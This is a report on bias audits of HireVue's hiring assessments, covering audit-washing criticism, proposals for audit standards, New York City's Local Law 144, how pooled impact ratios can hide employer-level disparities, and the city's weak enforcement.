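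Audit-washing is harder to prove against ORCAA. The firm disclosed in its report how narrow the audit was, but it also gave HireVue a sweeping favorable finding and closed by praising the company for volunteering. O'Neil knew that companies could use narrow audits to game the process, and she told Costanza-Chock and colleagues she feared that naive auditors could be "taken in" by them. Yet her firm left HireVue to describe the audit to the public, which did little to guard against audit-washing but fell short of taking part in it.

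Both academic papers cover the HireVue audit briefly and rely on Engler. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite him for the complaints about misrepresentation and nondisclosure, and Raji and colleagues repeat his phrase "highly limited". The criticism of the audit therefore comes largely from one person's reading of an eight-page report.

HireVue also deserves some credit. Engler conceded that its audit created slightly more transparency than a purely private review. He contrasted HireVue with Amazon, which found that its own résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned of this only years later, when a Reuters reporter uncovered it. ORCAA pointed out that most companies don't commission independent audits and that nobody had required HireVue to commission one.

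Harsh publicity could make other companies less willing to commission an audit. Auditors in the Costanza-Chock survey ranked clients' reluctance to be audited as one of their two biggest obstacles, along with cost. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing firm Parity, said many legal teams believe a company is safer if it doesn't know how far its models discriminate. Those lawyers could cite much in HireVue's experience to support their view. But most of the criticism concerned how HireVue described and restricted the audit, and a company can avoid that criticism by quoting its auditor accurately and posting the report without conditions. The criticism also didn't deter HireVue from publishing the summary of the Landers review three months later. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure, which suggests that gentler criticism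 would have led to fewer audits.

People who wanted more auditing disagreed about what to accept until good standards existed. Ryan Carrier, whose organization ForHumanity certifies AI auditors, told HR Brew that the HireVue and Pymetrics reports were "a consulting gig", because real audits have independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback loop to the client. The technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy replied, in effect, that good standards might take a decade or two and that companies could start at once with the four-fifths rule. That test costs little and produces a number, and neither audit gave the public a number for any finished model.

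### Who should write the standards?

Progress since then has mostly consisted of proposals. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), again including Raji, still found the field "muddled and imprecise" in *AI auditing*. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches can do harm. They say that internal audits easily turn into safety-washing, and that external audits are better but need credible standards, which industry cannot supply by itself. They want boards to set those standards, as in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting. An earlier version, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), also asked auditors to cover the whole development process as well as the finished product.

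HireVue agrees with part of this. In its letter to New York, it asked for clearly defined audit criteria, like those in finance and privacy. It also wanted the vendor to deliver the audit, mainly at the design stage, with periodic monitoring afterwards. This was reasonable, since a new product has no real applicants to study. But at the design stage, auditors can't see the pass marks that employers will later set. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) proposes that auditors examine the data, the model and its deployment. It argues for audits that the government mandates and oversees, carried out by professional auditors who follow established standards.

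In July 2026 Illinois adopted one piece of that program, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement takes effect in 2028 and does not apply to HireVue, which is not a developer of that kind.

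## What do HireVue's New York City bias audits tell the public?

ORCAA's report included no impact ratios for real groups of applicants. The public has been able to look up some ratios since July 2023, because New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish them. Several large employers have posted tables for HireVue's assessments.

### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it.

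Employers, not vendors such as HireVue, are responsible for meeting the audit requirement. But a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

Under the agency's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer whose recruiters give a HireVue tier and a résumé equal weight, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet this description.

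An independent auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the vendor or the employer during the audit or have a financial interest in either. The city has no list of approved auditors. Vendors may commission audits, so an auditor's fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, and ORCAA would probably have qualified as independent.

At a minimum, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The auditor may omit impact ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no action whatever the result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied as fully as one that publishes 0.95. Other discrimination laws still apply. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*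 that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The data must normally come from real applicants. An auditor may pool data from several employers, even if they were hiring for dissimilar jobs. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards.

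### What HireVue asked for

HireVue's October 2022 letter was about an earlier draft of these rules. The company asked for clear criteria and for vendor audits that customers could rely on, and it objected that the draft set no minimum sample size. It also doubted that publication would inform anyone, because "most laymen do not have sufficient knowledge to interpret statistical tables".

The final rule gave HireVue part of what it asked for. Employers can share an audit, but those already using the tool must contribute data to it. The rule still sets no minimum sample size, and the public gets tables with no required explanation of what counts as a good result. The agency credited its changes to comments from developers, employers, law firms and advocacy groups without naming any of them, so there is no way to tell whether HireVue's letter influenced the rule.

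### The published results

DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy in Washington, completed an audit of HireVue's tools on 5 July 2023, the day enforcement began, and the drug company Pfizer posted it. The audit, *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), covers ten assessments for interns and new graduates, using data on applicants across the country in 2021 and 2022. Each assessment sorts applicants into three tiers. The tables count those in the top and middle tiers as selected, the same cutoff Pfizer uses.

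Most of the results are reassuring. On Communication, which more than 29,000 people took, the impact ratio was 0.98 for women and 0.87 for Asian applicants. Only four of the file's 135 ratios are below 0.8. The lowest is 0.75, for 106 Black men on Safety and Compliance Orientation. Their selection rate was 57%, compared with 77% for white women.

If all these applicants had applied to one employer, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But the figures combine several employers, and DCI warns readers not to analyze them with methods meant for a single employer. The lowest of 135 ratios is also likely to look bad. DCI published no significance tests, so readers can't tell whether the 0.75 ratio reflects a real problem.

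On most of the assessments, about two-thirds of applicants passed. That is close to the lenient pass mark behind the figures that Landers reviewed. A later audit, posted by the clothing chain Burlington, also reports a stricter line. These are the results by race and ethnicity in DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024):

| Group | Rate, top or middle tier | Ratio | Rate, top tier only | Ratio |
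|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.55 | Comparator |
| White | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Black or African American | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Asian | 0.81 | Comparator | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Two or more races | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The comparator is the group DCI measures the others against. Asian applicants reached the middle tier or better almost as often as the other large groups, but their ratio for reaching the top tier was 0.79, just under four-fifths. For Asian men, whom DCI compared with white women, the ratio was 0.74.

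### How pooling can hide a bad result

DCI first analyzes each implementation, meaning one employer's use of the tool, separately. It includes a group only if the group makes up at least 2% of that implementation's sample and has at least three people on each side of the cutoff. It then averages the selection rates across implementations. For the impact ratios, it averages their logarithms and converts the result back into a ratio. Logarithms make sense here because they treat ratios of 0.5 and 2 as equal and opposite, so the two average to 1 instead of 1.25.

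Suppose the ratio for Black applicants is 0.60 at one employer and 1.10 at another. The natural logarithms, −0.511 and 0.095, average to −0.208, which converts back to a ratio of 0.81. Both employers can post a table showing 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although Black applicants at the first passed at only 60% of the comparator group's rate.

DCI had good reason to analyze the implementations separately, since jobs and applicant pools differ. The auditor in the city's worked example instead puts everyone in one table. But DCI must have had the separate ratios in order to average them, and it could have published how many fell below 0.8. The audits don't give the number of implementations either.

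The averaging also produces tables that look wrong. In the 2024 Adaptability audit, 16 men of two or more races had a selection rate of 0.50 for the top and middle tiers. The comparison group, white women, had a rate of 0.79. Dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.63, but the published ratio is 1.67. Under the city's definition, no ratio should exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate of the most selected group.

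The likely explanation is that the two rates come from different sets of employers. DCI requires at least six people from a group in each implementation, so the 16 men came from at most two implementations. The 0.79 for white women is an average over all the implementations with enough white women to analyze. If half of the 16 men passed and their ratio was 1.67, only about 30% of white women passed where those men applied.

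DCI warns that the ratios "cannot be computed directly from the aggregated selection rates", but a reader following the law's definition would divide those rates. HireVue was right that lay readers would struggle with the tables, but even a statistician couldn't recover the separate employers' results from them.

A study of another vendor shows how much pooling can hide. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Pymetrics, the company whose game-based software the Northeastern team had audited. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Under the data-sharing agreement, Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

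Across all positions combined, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. The affected positions were popular and received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

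These figures can't be applied to HireVue. Pymetrics built a model for each client from the gameplay of at least 50 current employees, so its results probably vary more between employers than those of HireVue's assessments for new graduates. About 60% of the applicants had not reported their race. Adverse impact also doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and the researchers had no measure of how well the recommended applicants would have done the job. But the study shows that a pooled ratio can look reassuring even when many individual positions have bad results. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that the city's guidance on pooling may lead auditors to combine positions instead.

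They also found that, of the people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict if the decisions were independent. An audit that calculates impact ratios from applications, without tracking each person across employers, would miss this harm.

### What the tables leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. Two of the researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has brought a complaint against HireVue. The team found identical figures in the HireVue audits that Pfizer, Burlington, JetBlue and Citizens had posted, and concluded that the four probably shared some of the same underlying analyses. The rules allow this, but it means one company's table may reveal very little to applicants about how the tool works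 at that company.

The audits also don't test validity, meaning whether the scores predict good work, because the law doesn't require it. The law covers only race and sex, not age or disability, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes such gaps partly to industry lobbying.

Missing demographic data is another common problem, since the tables exclude anyone whose race or sex is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. They concede that this assumption is unrealistic, and the figure was 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. HireVue's audits are missing fairly little demographic data. Race was unknown for about 2.5% of applicants on Communication in the 2023 audit, though for about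 12% on Adaptability in 2024.

HireVue's audits also used data from real applicants. Some other auditors used test data, and in at least one case the scores came from a random number generator.

The omission of disability matters because the complaint against HireVue and Intuit alleges discrimination by disability and race. The ACLU, its Colorado affiliate, the legal group Public Justice and a law firm filed it in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Public Justice (2025). It alleges violations of Colorado and federal law, so it doesn't depend on Local Law 144. The deaf Indigenous employee, D.K., speaks with a deaf accent and had applied to become a seasonal manager, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025).

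According to *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer, D.K. alleges that parts of HireVue's platform had no subtitles and that she asked for human captioning and was refused. After her rejection, she received feedback advising her to "practice active listening", which she called "deeply offensive" in an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma. The complaint also alleges that the platform performs worse for deaf and non-white speakers.

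HireVue's chief executive says Intuit used no AI-based assessment. If so, the claim that software misjudged her speech fails, though the claim about captions could still stand. If Intuit did use one, the software could plausibly have misjudged her, because HireVue scores a transcript and a deaf accent could cause errors in it. The city's audits would not reveal such a problem because they have no category for disability. In its letter to the city, HireVue cited research by one of its staff that found no difference between autistic people and others in the results of its games. That research is useful evidence about the games, but not about how well the software transcribes deaf speakers.

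### Did employers comply?

Few employers have published bias audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that researchers counted nineteen in the law's first six months. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

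For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, which Gerchick and colleagues summarize, Wright and colleagues searched systematically and found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They point out that this low count doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. An employer that posts nothing may be violating the law, may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), or may have decided that its tool doesn't count as one. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 386 impact ratios they found, 96% were above 0.8. That may partly reflect selection, since employers with bad results have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

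The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Both write for DCI, HireVue's auditor, which has a business interest in stricter enforcement.

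The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the city's review of 32 companies. The city had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the independence of auditors or the quality of the audits. The city had taken the 32 names from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could not have caught an employer that had published none.

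The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, review audits more carefully and check that employers renew them each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

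Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement relies on complaints from applicants who know that software scored them, and an employer that ignores the law won't have notified them.
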